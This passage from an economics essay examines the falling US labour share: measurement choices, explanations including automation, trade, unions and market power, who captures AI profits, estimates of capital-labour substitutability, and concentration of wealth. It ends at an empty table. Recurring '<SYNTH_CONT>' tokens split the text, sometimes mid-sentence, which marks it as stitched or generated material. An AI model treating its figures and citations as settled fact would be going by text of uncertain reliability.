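The latest drop came between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The labour share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes indexes of both for all businesses, including farms. On those figures, the labour share was 3 per cent below its 2017 level both at the start of 2024 and in mid-2025. By mid-2026 it was more than 6 per cent below, a fall in the share itself of nearly two percentage points in a year.

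Over that year, hourly pay rose by 3.5 per cent and output per hour by 2.1 per cent, so labour cost per unit of output rose by 1.4 per cent. The price of a unit rose by 4.7 per cent. Non-labour payments per unit, which include profits, interest and depreciation, rose by 8.8 per cent.

Part of this may be temporary. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that oil prices pushed up inflation that spring and summer. American oil producers earn more per barrel as soon as the price jumps, while wages take longer to catch up. But Phillips also quotes a JPMorgan economist, Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on capital in companies outside finance rose after the pandemic and has stayed higher, which a few months of expensive oil can't explain.

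Small movements in the series mean little because revisions can be larger. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported a first estimate of 54.1 per cent for early 2026. By August the Bureau's figure for the same quarter was 53.7, according to Burns (2026), *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low*. That revision is four times as large as the change between the second and third quarters.

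### What the figures count

Other published figures are lower. Pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The headline of Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) gives the same milestone as a share of GDP. GDP adds up spending on what the economy produces, and gross domestic income adds up what people and firms earn from producing it. In theory the two are equal, but in practice they differ slightly.

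The Commerce Department's figure covers the whole economy. It includes government offices and charities, which raise the labour share because they pay wages but make no profit. It also counts as income the rent that homeowners would pay if they did not own their homes, which lowers the share because owner-occupied housing employs almost nobody. Counting none of what self-employed people earn as pay lowers it too. The Bureau's series for business leaves out government, charities and owner-occupied housing, and estimates the pay of the self-employed.

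That estimate is crude. A plumber with his own firm earns one income, which is partly a wage and partly a return on his van and tools. To split it, the Bureau assumes that he earns as much per hour for his work as employees in the same sector. If they earn 45 dollars an hour and he works 2,000 hours, the Bureau counts 90,000 dollars as his labour income, whatever his firm made. If it made only 40,000, the Bureau counts his capital income as minus 50,000. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, estimated that about a third of the fall in the published labour share up to then came from this method.

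Tax law creates a similar problem inside companies. Owners of some American companies pay less tax if they take their earnings as profit instead of salary, so income that a doctor or consultant earns by working in their own practice can be counted as capital income. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) attributes about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since the late 1970s to this relabelling. The third that Elsby and colleagues found is for a different data series, so the two can't be added together.

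How statisticians account for intellectual property matters even more. Suppose a firm has value added of 100 after paying its suppliers, including 10 for software, and pays 60 in wages. Statisticians used to treat the software as a running cost, like electricity, which gives a labour share of 60 per cent. They now treat it as investment, which raises value added to 110 and lowers the labour share to 54.5 per cent, although nobody's pay has changed.

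The new rule made the downward trend steeper, because firms have put a growing part of output into software and research. It did not cause a sudden jump in the series, because the statisticians applied it to past years as well. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that under the old accounting the American labour share has hardly any downward trend. Counting software as investment is reasonable, since a firm that buys it owns something that earns money for years. But on this account, much of the fall reflects firms' growing investment, and the owners have to spend the extra income on the next round of software.

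Depreciation also affects the measured labour share. If output is 100, wages are 55 and 15 goes to replacing worn-out equipment, the labour share is 55 per cent of total output but about 65 per cent of the 85 left for people to spend. Computers and software lose value quickly, so as firms use more of them, the labour share measured before subtracting depreciation falls faster than the share measured after subtracting it.

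Barr grants that changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital explain part of the fall, but says a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. That seems right for the past few years at least, because none of these accounting issues is likely to have changed enough to lower the labour share by two points in twelve months.

### Whether it happened elsewhere

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) uses data on companies around the world. The labour share fell in 42 of the 59 countries with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012, and the global share fell by about five percentage points from roughly 64 per cent. Because the fall was so widespread, it seemed to have a global cause.

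Gutiérrez and Piton (2020), in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share*, disputed that the decline was global. The American corporate sector includes little housing and no self-employed people, but many other countries' statistics include plenty of both in theirs. After removing housing and self-employment everywhere, they found that the labour share had fallen sharply in the United States since 2000 but had been fairly stable in most other large rich countries. Autor and Kausik's data are consistent with this, since they show the share rising slightly in Japan and ten European countries after 1995.

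Firms in Germany and France buy the same computers and robots as American firms, at about the same prices, so if cheap machines alone had lowered the American labour share, the European shares should have fallen too. Conditions more particular to the United States probably played a part, such as its exposure to imports, weak unions or large technology companies. But European labour law may have delayed the effect of the same technology, so the comparison doesn't rule out technology as a cause.

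### Machines, imports and unions

Karabarbounis and Neiman blamed the decline on investment goods becoming about 25 per cent cheaper relative to consumer goods. In the CES function, the capital share is proportional to the rental price of capital raised to the power 1 − σ. They estimate σ at about 1.25. Starting from a capital share of 36 per cent, a 25 per cent fall in the rental price raises the share to 38.7 per cent, so the labour share falls by 2.7 points, about half of the global decline.

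This argument requires σ to be above 1. With σ at 0.5, the same fall in price would have *raised* the labour share by nearly five points. Karabarbounis and Neiman got their value by comparing long-run trends across countries, but most other estimates are below 1. Casey and Horii also find that the pace at which capital goods improved does not account for the fall since 2000, which counts against this explanation.

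Automation can lower the labour share whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the effects of automation and new tasks on the demand for labour in the United States roughly cancelled out between 1947 and 1987, but that over the next thirty years automation reduced demand about twice as fast as new tasks raised it. They infer both effects from changes in each industry's labour share, after allowing for changes in the prices of labour and capital. If firms in an industry used market power to raise their prices, the industry's labour share would fall and the method would count that fall as automation.

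Trade can lower the labour share without any new technology. Suppose an American shirt company has value added of 100, of which 40 comes from sewing and 60 from design and sales. Sewing pays 32 in wages and the rest pays 30, so the labour share is 62 per cent. If the company moves the sewing abroad, the part that stays has a labour share of 50 per cent. Elsby and colleagues found that American industries with larger increases in import competition had larger falls in their labour shares, and that the manufacturing and trade sectors accounted for most of the national decline. They called offshoring a leading potential explanation. The timing also fits quite well, since China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. However, industries under pressure from imports also have strong reasons to automate, which weakens this evidence.

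Union membership fell from 20 per cent of American employees in 1983 to about 10 per cent in 2024. Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, argue that workers used to collect part of their employers' rents, meaning income above what is needed to keep capital or labour in use. They infer these rents from the extra pay that union members and workers in large firms or well-paying industries earned for the same kind of work. By their estimate, the rents that workers received fell by about half as a fraction of corporate output between the early 1980s and the 2010s. On this view, the labour share fell because owners took a larger part of existing rents, not because firms became more monopolistic.

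Elsby and colleagues found weak support for the decline of unions as a cause, and the timing fits poorly. Union membership had already fallen by about a third before 2000, while the labour share barely moved. Stansbury and Summers use a broader notion of worker power, which includes pressure from shareholders to cut labour costs, and changes in that power are harder to date.

Each of these studies is meant to explain a large part of the decline, but Grossman and Oberfield (2022) observe in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* that the estimates in the literature add up to many times the actual fall. One reason is that most studies compare industries, regions or firms. If the labour share fell two percentage points more in industries that faced heavy import competition, that is good evidence that imports affected those industries. It doesn't show how much imports changed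 the national share, because displaced workers move elsewhere, customers switch suppliers, and wages change even in industries that face no imports.

### When the gains are rents

The two-factor and task models assume competitive markets, and many economists doubt that US markets were competitive after 2000. When a firm has few rivals, part of what its owners earn is a rent rather than payment for the use of machines.

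Suppose a firm pays 60 for labour and 40 for capital, including the return its investors need. Under competition it sells its output for 100 and the labour share is 60 per cent. If the firm gains enough market power to charge 125 for the same output, labour gets 48 per cent, capital gets 32 per cent and 20 per cent is rent. The labour share falls even though the firm has replaced no workers with machines and its technology has not changed. The result does not depend on σ or on which multiplier improved.

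Market power lowers the shares of both capital and labour, while automation raises the income of capital itself, so the capital share offers a way to distinguish them. In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, Barkai (2020) estimated what American companies outside finance would have paid to rent their buildings, equipment and software between 1984 and 2014, using the return that investors required plus depreciation. The labour and capital shares each fell by about seven percentage points, while pure profit, the remainder, rose by 13 or 14 points.

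The remainder, pure profit, is sensitive to the return investors require, which nobody observes directly. Take a company with output of 100, wages of 60 and capital worth 200 that depreciates by 7 per cent a year. If investors require a return of 6 per cent, capital costs 26 and pure profit is 14. If they require 9 per cent, because shares are riskier than they look, capital costs 32 and pure profit is 8. Barkai's result follows largely from the steep fall in interest rates after 1984. If the return that shareholders require did not fall with them, much of the apparent profit is an ordinary return on capital.

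Karabarbounis and Neiman pressed this objection in *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2018). They extended the calculation backwards and found that it also produces large profits in the 1960s and 1970s, when real interest rates were low too. Growing monopoly since the 1980s doesn't explain that pattern, and they think it more likely that the method gets the cost of capital wrong.

Markups are a more direct measure. A markup is the percentage by which a product's price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) uses the accounts of listed American companies to estimate that the average markup rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. The typical firm's markup hardly changed. The increase came from firms whose markups were already high, and from their growing share of sales.

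A markup of 61 per cent is hard to reconcile with the national accounts. If unit costs did not depend on scale, 38 cents of every dollar of sales would be profit. Firms spend about half of their sales on one another's products, so profit would be about three quarters of value added, but labour receives more than half. Susanto Basu raised a similar objection in 2019. De Loecker and colleagues reply that firms now have much larger overheads, such as research and marketing, which absorb most of the markup. They estimate that profit rose by about seven cents per dollar of sales. But if overheads are a cost of making and selling things, they may belong in the markup calculation, and Traina (2018) found only a modest rise in markups when he included them.

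In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found that most of the fall in American census data from 1982 to 2012 came from a shift towards large firms with low labour shares. For example, if an industry has two firms of equal size, with labour shares of 70 and 40 per cent, the industry's share is 55 per cent. If the second firm grows until it produces 70 per cent of the industry's output, the industry's share falls to 49 per cent, although neither firm has changed how it divides its income. In the census data, the labour share also fell more in industries where sales became more concentrated.

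It is harder to explain how the large firms got large. Autor and colleagues favour the explanation that globalisation and new technology let the most productive firms win more customers, in which case the market may have become more competitive. But the data would look similar if dominant firms were buying their rivals or locking customers in. Another explanation for the falling labour share involves no market power. Hubmer and Restrepo (2021) point out in *Not a Typical Firm* that automation has fixed costs, so large firms automate first and their labour shares fall, while the typical firm's share stays the same or rises.

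### Who earns the profits from AI

The same distinction between rents and ordinary returns applies to AI. Owners of data centres will earn a return on them in any case, but the industry's largest profits so far have gone to Nvidia, which sells the chips. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia made a profit of 73 billion dollars after tax on sales of 130 billion, up from a profit of 4 billion two years earlier. Such a high margin is a sign of rent, because few other firms could supply comparable chips in quantity.

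Cloud companies, which buy the chips and rent out computing power, were also very profitable, though mostly from ordinary computing. In 2024, Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of about $40 billion on sales of about $108 billion. Developers of AI models did much worse. Press reports that year put OpenAI's expected loss at about $5 billion on revenue of under $4 billion.

Competition explains part of that difference. Suppose a developer spends a billion dollars training a model that then costs one dollar per million words to run. The developer can charge 20 dollars per million words, and so earn a rent, only while no rival has a model as good. Once a rival matches it, either firm can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so the price falls towards one dollar, which leaves nothing to cover the cost of training.

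Prices have roughly followed this pattern. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 reported that the price of using a model about as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell from 20 dollars per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Better chips and algorithms account for some of that drop, but developers could not keep the savings. Customers who want the best model still pay much more, so prices erode quickly for old models but only partly for new ones.

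In a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr described two extremes. AI could become a cheap commodity that small firms use as easily as large ones, or a few AI firms could dominate and most of the returns could go to their owners. He takes the case for concentration from the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who stress that firms with more data and computing power get better models, which favours large firms. AI also speeds up research on the next model. If that effect is strong, a leader could pull away from its rivals instead of losing its lead within months, and the price competition of recent years would be a poor guide to the future.

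When models are cheap and interchangeable, the rent goes to the suppliers of whatever is still scarce. For now that includes advanced chips, though Google and Amazon design their own and want to spend less on Nvidia's. Firms that use AI may also keep some of the gain if they have few rivals, because they can cut costs without lowering prices. In a competitive industry, cheaper AI leads to lower prices for customers. Some of the rent also goes to the AI companies' own engineers, whose salaries and share awards count as labour income.

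Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that large firms usually capture the first gains from a new technology. In the 1990s a handful of companies invested early and collected the first returns, but cheaper software then raised productivity across the economy and wages followed. He sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable, and he thinks the labour share could fall below 50 per cent if the gains stay with a small number of firms.

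### How much of the fall AI could have caused

Even if AI caused the whole fall in the labour share since the beginning of 2024, it would account for about two of the eleven points lost since 2000. The other nine came before many firms used generative AI. Machine learning ran search engines and online advertising well before then, so AI in a broader sense may have helped a few technology companies to grow so large, but the evidence on superstar firms already includes that effect.

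Even two points is probably too high. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. If those businesses produced a quarter of output, their labour shares would have had to fall by more than seven points in about a year to lower the national share by nearly two. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so its users may produce half of output or more, but at half, the required fall would still be between three and four points.

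The data do not show employers cutting their wage bills either. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hours worked outside farming rose by 0.2 per cent and hourly pay by 4.2 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in that quarter, the fastest since 2020, but since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, close to the long-run average of 2.2. Daco attributes the recent productivity gains mostly to a decade of older automation, restrained hiring and investment. Barr said in July that there was little evidence of AI displacing workers across the economy, though AI may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations.

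AI could also lower the labour share without replacing any workers, by raising the profits of the firms that supply it. Between early 2023 and early 2025, Nvidia's annual profit rose by about 0.3 per cent of American business output. Even if all of that increase were added to American income, it would lower the labour share by less than 0.2 percentage points. If the profits of all AI suppliers have since grown by five times that amount, the direct effect is still less than one percentage point.

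The building boom has a smaller effect on the labour share than its size suggests. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of 450 billion dollars in the summer of 2026, up from about 50 billion a year until 2023. Buying an imported server leaves GDP unchanged, because it raises investment and imports by the same amount and imports are subtracted from GDP. The server starts to affect the labour share when firms use it to produce something, since the income it earns then counts as capital income. Much of any effect AI has on the labour share would therefore appear only after the servers are running and businesses have found uses for them.

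## How easily AI and other capital replace labour: the estimates

Once AI servers are running, their effect on the labour share will depend partly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Economists have published thousands of estimates of σ since the 1960s. Most careful estimates are below 1, which would mean that cheaper machines raise the labour share. Nearly all the estimates are for capital that predates modern AI. The few studies of AI itself use very different measures and reach opposite conclusions.

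### Why the same data fit different answers

σ is hard to estimate because national statistics include the income shares and the amounts of capital and labour, but not A_K or A_L. Suppose capital per worker doubles over 35 years while the capital share rises from 35 to 40 per cent. If A_K and A_L grew at the same rate, the share formula gives a σ of about 1.45. But the same figures also fit a σ of 0.5 if A_L/A_K rose to about two and a half times its initial value. In that case, the extra capital alone would have cut the capital share to 21 per cent, and the rise in A_L/A_K would have brought it up to 40 per cent.

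Data on output add a second equation, but there are three unknowns, σ and the growth of each of the two multipliers. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that researchers cannot determine both σ and the direction of technical change from such data unless they assume something about how technology evolves.

The usual assumption is that technology changes smoothly. Researchers then estimate the production function together with equations for the wage and the return on capital. The smooth trend stands for technology, and the remaining movements reveal σ. Del Río and Rebelo (2025), in *OECD labour share trends*, applied this method to 29 rich countries and found that σ was probably below 1 in most of them. They also list earlier estimates, including these for the United States:

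| Period | σ | Growth of A_L, % a year | Growth of A_K, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1998 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 1952–2009 | 0.44 to 0.72 | 2.0 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 1960–2005 | 0.18 to 0.62 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 1947–2010 | 0.84 | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| 1950–2014 | 0.82 to 0.86 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 4.0 to 5.9 |

All five studies put σ below 1, but their results differ on whether American capital was improving by almost 6 per cent a year or getting worse. The last two have nearly the same σ but opposite results for technology. This can happen because a production function with a σ of 0.84 is close to Cobb-Douglas, under which capital-augmenting and labour-augmenting progress cannot be told apart. Estimates of σ for other countries vary more. Those for Canada run from 0.92 to 2.22, and one for South Africa is 1.32.

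Del Río and Rebelo find that labour's efficiency (A_L) rose and capital's efficiency (A_K) fell in most countries. They calculate that this lowered the labour share by an average of 0.33 per cent a year, while the growth of capital per worker raised it by 0.28 per cent. They recommend policies to halt the decline in capital's efficiency, but in a task model that decline may just be the effect of automation. Slowing automation would then halt the decline but also give up the output that automation brings.

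### Comparing factories, countries and studies

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, avoided some of these difficulties by comparing American factories at one point in time. Wages differ between cities, but factories everywhere can buy much the same machines. If factories use 10 per cent more capital per worker where wages are 20 per cent higher, σ within a factory is about 0.5.

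The national σ is higher than the σ within a factory, because a rise in wages also shifts customers from factories that use a lot of labour to factories that use little. Suppose σ within each factory is 0.4 and a factory that raises its price by 1 per cent loses 4 per cent of its sales. If the shift between factories has a weight of 5 per cent, σ for the whole industry is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 4, or 0.58. The weight is larger when factories differ more in how much capital they use. Oberfield and Raval estimate a σ of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing as a whole. Alwyn Young's 2025 estimates are slightly lower, at about 0.4 to 0.5.

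The factory comparison measures how firms respond to wages with existing technology, because all the factories choose from the same machines in the same year. It covers only manufacturing, whereas much of the work AI might do is in offices.

Karabarbounis and Neiman inferred their figure of about 1.25 from the fact that the labour share fell further in countries where investment goods became cheaper faster. The inference holds only if the countries with the fastest price falls were not also automating faster or opening to trade for other reasons. It also treats the price of a machine as a guide to the annual cost of using one, which depends on interest rates as well. When Glover and Short (2020) accounted for this in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, they got a σ near or below 1. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the gap between Karabarbounis and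 Neiman's estimate and Oberfield and Raval's largely to methods and assumptions. Trammell cites a different comparison of countries, in which technologically advanced countries with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as they would if σ were below 1.

Knoblach, Rößler and Zwerschke (2019) analysed 2,419 estimates for the United States from 77 studies and put the long-run σ for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies of many countries. The average was 0.9, but they concluded that a well-designed study would find about 0.3.

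Gechert and colleagues traced the difference to three causes. The first is publication bias. Researchers tend to discard negative estimates of σ, which make no sense, but publish estimates that are too high by the same amount because they look reasonable. The second is the use of comparisons between countries, which produce higher values than data on firms or industries. The third is that some studies look only at how firms hire workers and ignore how they choose machines, which also produces higher values. Karabarbounis and Neiman's study compares countries, so their high figure fits this pattern.

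The case that σ was below 1 for past capital is therefore strong, but its exact value is uncertain, and the difference matters. If effective capital rises tenfold and capital starts with 40 per cent of income, capital's share falls to 0.3 per cent if σ is 0.3 and to 27 per cent if σ is 0.8.

### Software as a guide to AI

Software is the older kind of capital that most resembles AI. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) estimates σ from average changes in prices and income shares over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019, using data on nine industries in twelve countries. The estimates are 0.54 between capital and labour, 0.39 between software and all other inputs, and 0.82 between all digital capital and other inputs.

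σ between two inputs is harder to define when a firm uses more than two, because a change in one price can affect how much it uses of all of them. When computers get cheaper, for example, a firm may replace some clerks and also buy new office furniture. Bontadini and colleagues therefore estimated how the ratio of two inputs responds to the price of one of them when firms can adjust all the others too. Their estimates are also below 1 for every pair they tested, ranging from 0.38 to 0.89. In a simulation where digital capital gets 10 per cent cheaper every year, its share of costs falls to zero within 30 years and the labour share rises.

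The share reaches zero only because Bontadini and colleagues' equation subtracts a nearly constant amount each year. With a constant σ below 1, it would shrink towards zero without reaching it. They acknowledge a more serious problem with their data. When an insurance company rents AI from a cloud provider, national statistics record the payment as the purchase of a service, like cleaning. The income from that AI then appears as capital income in the provider's industry, software, rather than in insurance, where the AI is used. Their estimates leave out the software industry, so their σ could miss much of the substitution that AI brings.

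### AI as a separate input

Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimated a σ for AI directly in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*. Their model extends one from 2000 in which equipment complements skilled workers more than unskilled ones. It adds AI as another kind of capital, which firms combine with a bundle of skilled labour and equipment.

No official series of AI capital exists, so they built one from the prices of AI chips. These prices, adjusted for each chip's speed, memory and power use, fell by 97 per cent between 2013 and 2024, or about 27 per cent a year. The stock of AI capital grew from 15 billion dollars in 2018 to 625 billion in 2024. They estimate σ between AI and the bundle at 0.89, which makes the two gross complements. AI's weight in production is only about 2.4 per cent.

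A σ of 0.89 is too close to 1 to have much effect on incomes. If AI gets 2.4 per cent of the income that it and the bundle earn together, a tenfold rise in effective AI capital cuts its share to 1.8 per cent when σ is 0.89 and raises it to 2.9 per cent when σ is 1.1. Six years of data on such a small input are hardly enough to distinguish the two values of σ. In those years a few technology companies also owned most of the chips and used many of them to train models, so the estimate is a poor guide to how an ordinary firm chooses between AI and staff. The model also assumes that AI belongs with skilled workers, so it does not test whether AI replaces unskilled workers more easily.

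Economists who model other places or questions have to assume a value for σ. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) studies developing economies and tries values from 0.8 to 1.6, because nobody has estimated σ for AI in Latin America. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) finds that AI lowers the labour share if σ between AI and labour is above 1, but lowers wages only if it is above about 3. The second threshold is higher because ordinary capital, such as buildings, complements AI and labour together. If ordinary capital is fixed and always receives a third of income, more AI reduces the wage only when σ exceeds 3, which is one divided by that share.

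### A lower share in Europe, a higher one in China

Other researchers test whether the labour share falls where there is more AI, without estimating σ. *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour*, by Minniti, Prettner and colleagues, summarises their study of 238 regions in 21 European countries from 2000 to 2017. The study found that a doubling of a region's AI patenting went with a fall of 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points in its labour share, mostly because the wages of medium- and high-skilled workers grew less.

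The article behind that summary, *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions* (2025), gives the range as 0.5 to 1.6 *per cent* of the labour share. The share averaged 52 per cent, so this is only 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. The article attributes a reduction of 0.09 to 0.31 points to AI alone.

Patents record where people invent AI, which may be far from where firms use it. A laboratory in Munich can patent a system that replaces clerks in Lisbon. Inventive regions also spend more on research, which statisticians count as investment, so part of the European result may come from accounting. The data end five years before ChatGPT's release, so they cover earlier systems such as image recognition.

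In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, Zhu, Chen and Zhang counted how often the annual reports of Chinese listed companies used any of 221 AI terms, with 34,105 annual observations from 2008 to 2022. Companies whose reports used the terms more often paid a larger share of income to workers, and they employed more high-skilled people without shedding many low-skilled ones. Zhu, Chen and Zhang conclude that AI complemented skilled labour.

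Their main estimate is that a ten-point rise in AI intensity raises the labour share by 2.3 points. AI intensity is the logarithm of one plus the number of AI terms, so it is unclear what ten points means. If it means a rise of 0.1 in the logarithm, a company with the average score would have a labour share 21 points above that of a company that never mentions AI, which is not credible when the average share is 13 per cent. The result is plausible if ten points means a rise of 1, or nearly a tripling of mentions.

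The Chinese labour share is also an unusual measure. It is the cash paid to employees divided by sales, without subtracting what the company buys from suppliers. Suppose a company has sales of 100, buys parts for 70, and splits the other 30 equally between workers and owners. Its labour share on this measure is 15 per cent. If it starts making half the parts itself and still splits the rest equally, the measure rises to more than 30 per cent. Companies that talk about AI may simply do more of their own work, or employ more engineers to build AI products.

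Even without these flaws, both results could be true. A company that adopts AI may hire specialists and raise its own labour share while taking customers from competitors that employ more people. In the earlier example of two firms with labour shares of 70 and 40 per cent, the industry's share would still fall from 55 to 51 per cent if each firm's share rose by two points while the second firm grew. Regional data include such shifts between firms, which comparisons of a company with its own past leave out.

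### What a σ below 1 leaves out

Estimates of σ from past capital describe what happens when machines get cheaper at the work they already do. They are a poor guide to what would happen if AI also took over work that machines don't do now.

Bontadini and colleagues point out that when people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, an estimate of σ from national data measures ε, the elasticity between tasks, and contains no information about how many tasks machines can do.

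The task model from earlier sections shows how much this matters. In one example, ε is 0.5, capital receives 40 per cent of income, and machines do 81 per cent of tasks, which is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American private business in 2023. The stock of machines then grows tenfold.

| Tasks that machines do afterwards | Capital share |
|---|---|
| 81% | 6% |
| 93% | About 40% |
| 97% | 79% |

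A correct estimate of σ would be 0.5 in every row, yet the final capital share ranges from 6 to 79 per cent. Jones and Liu (2022) call the contest between better machines and automation a tug of war. Luduvice and Pinheiro's model also separates σ from automation. They simulate AI doing more tasks by doubling its weight in production and leaving σ at 0.89.

Automation can eventually change σ as well. Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* (2021) shows that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the other steps, while automating the last step lowers it. Data from before the last step is automated would therefore show people and machines as complements, even though they stop being complements once it is. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* makes the same argument for the whole economy. As capital becomes able to do more of what people do, σ rises,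 perhaps unevenly, until capital and labour are gross substitutes.

The old estimates are still useful for the period before that. They suggest that ε is low, and it depends largely on what people want to buy and how products fit together, which AI is less likely to change. A hospital would still need nursing if diagnoses were free. Bontadini and colleagues add that technology sometimes removes the need for a task altogether, as online shopping did for much of the work in shops. If AI reorganises production in this way, even ε could rise.

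### Signs that σ is rising

Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking the price of using AI capital alongside the share of income that goes to it. When the price falls, a rising share suggests that σ between AI and labour is above 1, and a falling share suggests that it is below 1.

The price estimates come from 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026, with two outliers left out of the trend. Developers' prices for their leading models fell by 24.5 per cent a year. Adjusted for the models' capability, prices fell by 38.5 per cent a year, though with so few releases the true rate could be anywhere from 14 to 56 per cent. At 38.5 per cent a year, the adjusted price would fall to less than a quarter of its starting level in three years. If wages and employment stayed the same, AI's income relative to labour's would then roughly halve if the elasticity of substitution, σ, were 0.5,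 and more than quadruple if it were 2.

Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 per cent. These figures imply that the price of a unit of AI output fell by almost 90 per cent a year and that σ was about 1.4. If the price instead fell at the slower rate estimated by Bontadini and colleagues, the same growth in spending implies a σ of about 2.8.

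Neither number is a good estimate of σ. Companies built data centres for customers they expected to have later, so much of the spending was not a response to the current price. Firms were also finding their first uses for AI, which raises spending whatever the value of σ. In a similar phase in the 1990s, computers' share of income rose and then fell again. A rising share would be stronger evidence if it continued after most firms had adopted AI.

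A rise in the share outside the technology industry would also be stronger evidence. Bontadini and colleagues find that the income share of American digital capital has risen sharply since 2017, but mostly within the industries that produce software, with only a modest rise elsewhere. The rise elsewhere is larger when they count payments for cloud services as capital income of the firms that use them, but those payments include plenty of ordinary computing.

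The national labour share is a less precise signal, because taxes and market power also affect it. Haver Analytics notes that the official American figure counts customs duties as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive them, and duties have risen a lot recently. It calculates that, excluding such taxes, labour's share had not fallen in the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared.

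The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a project on which Trammell works, follows twelve indicators of an AI-driven transformation. It does not include σ, because timely and consistent estimates are too hard to maintain. In July 2026 the researchers saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. They rated the capital share and the share of software and research in firms' assets as strong evidence. But they compare each indicator with its level in 2010, so a trend that began long before modern AI and simply continued can count as strong evidence.

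Their most original indicator measures how close capital is to reproducing itself. It traces a dollar spent on a product through the whole supply chain to find how much goes to capital rather than labour, a figure the researchers call the network-adjusted capital share. Suppose a chip factory pays 20 cents of each dollar to the owners of its equipment, 30 cents to its workers and 50 cents to suppliers, and 40 per cent of the suppliers' money eventually goes to capital. The network-adjusted capital share is then 40 per cent, made up of 20 cents paid directly and 20 cents paid through suppliers. At 100 per cent, machines would make more machines without any human work, and the supply of labour would no longer limit the growth of capital.

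The supply chain matters because a factory's own accounts show only part of the labour and capital used to make its product. In American semiconductor manufacturing, capital's direct share of costs was 13.9 per cent in 2019, 19.3 per cent in 2021 and 17.4 per cent in 2022, according to FRED's *Capital Share for Manufacturing*, an official data series. Most of the remaining cost is wages and purchases from suppliers, who also use labour and capital.

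The network-adjusted capital share for electronics was flat or falling slightly in July 2026, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier this century. If the measure counts profits as capital income, a chip company that raised its prices would increase the share without replacing any workers. A rise would therefore need to be checked against profit margins, but a flat share is fairly good evidence that people are still necessary somewhere in the supply chain.

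The most direct test would repeat Oberfield and Raval's comparison with AI in place of machinery. If similar firms in different cities pay the same price for AI, and those facing higher wages spend more on AI relative to their wage bills, σ between AI and labour is above 1. Economists would need to know how much each firm spends on AI, which national accounts do not yet separate from other software and cloud services.

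## Who owns the capital, and what that ownership buys in politics

A fall in the labour share makes the rich better off relative to everyone else only if ownership of capital is more unequal than pay. Suppose the best-off tenth of households earns 30 per cent of all pay and receives 70 per cent of all capital income. With a labour share of 60 per cent, that tenth gets 46 per cent of the country's income. If the labour share falls to 40 per cent, the tenth's share rises to 54 per cent. The 8-point gain is the 20-point rise in the capital share multiplied by the 40-point gap between the tenth's share of capital income and its share of pay.

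### Who owns American capital

In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1 per cent of American households held 32.5 per cent of household wealth, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989 (Beren 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The poorer half held 2.3 per cent. Stock ownership is even more concentrated. The top tenth own 88 per cent of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts (Liverance 2026, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*). The top 0.1 per cent, about 137,000 households worth an average of $204 million each, own almost as much stock as the rest of the top 1 per cent combined (Osmonbekov 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*).

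| Households, by wealth | Share of wealth | Share of stocks and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|
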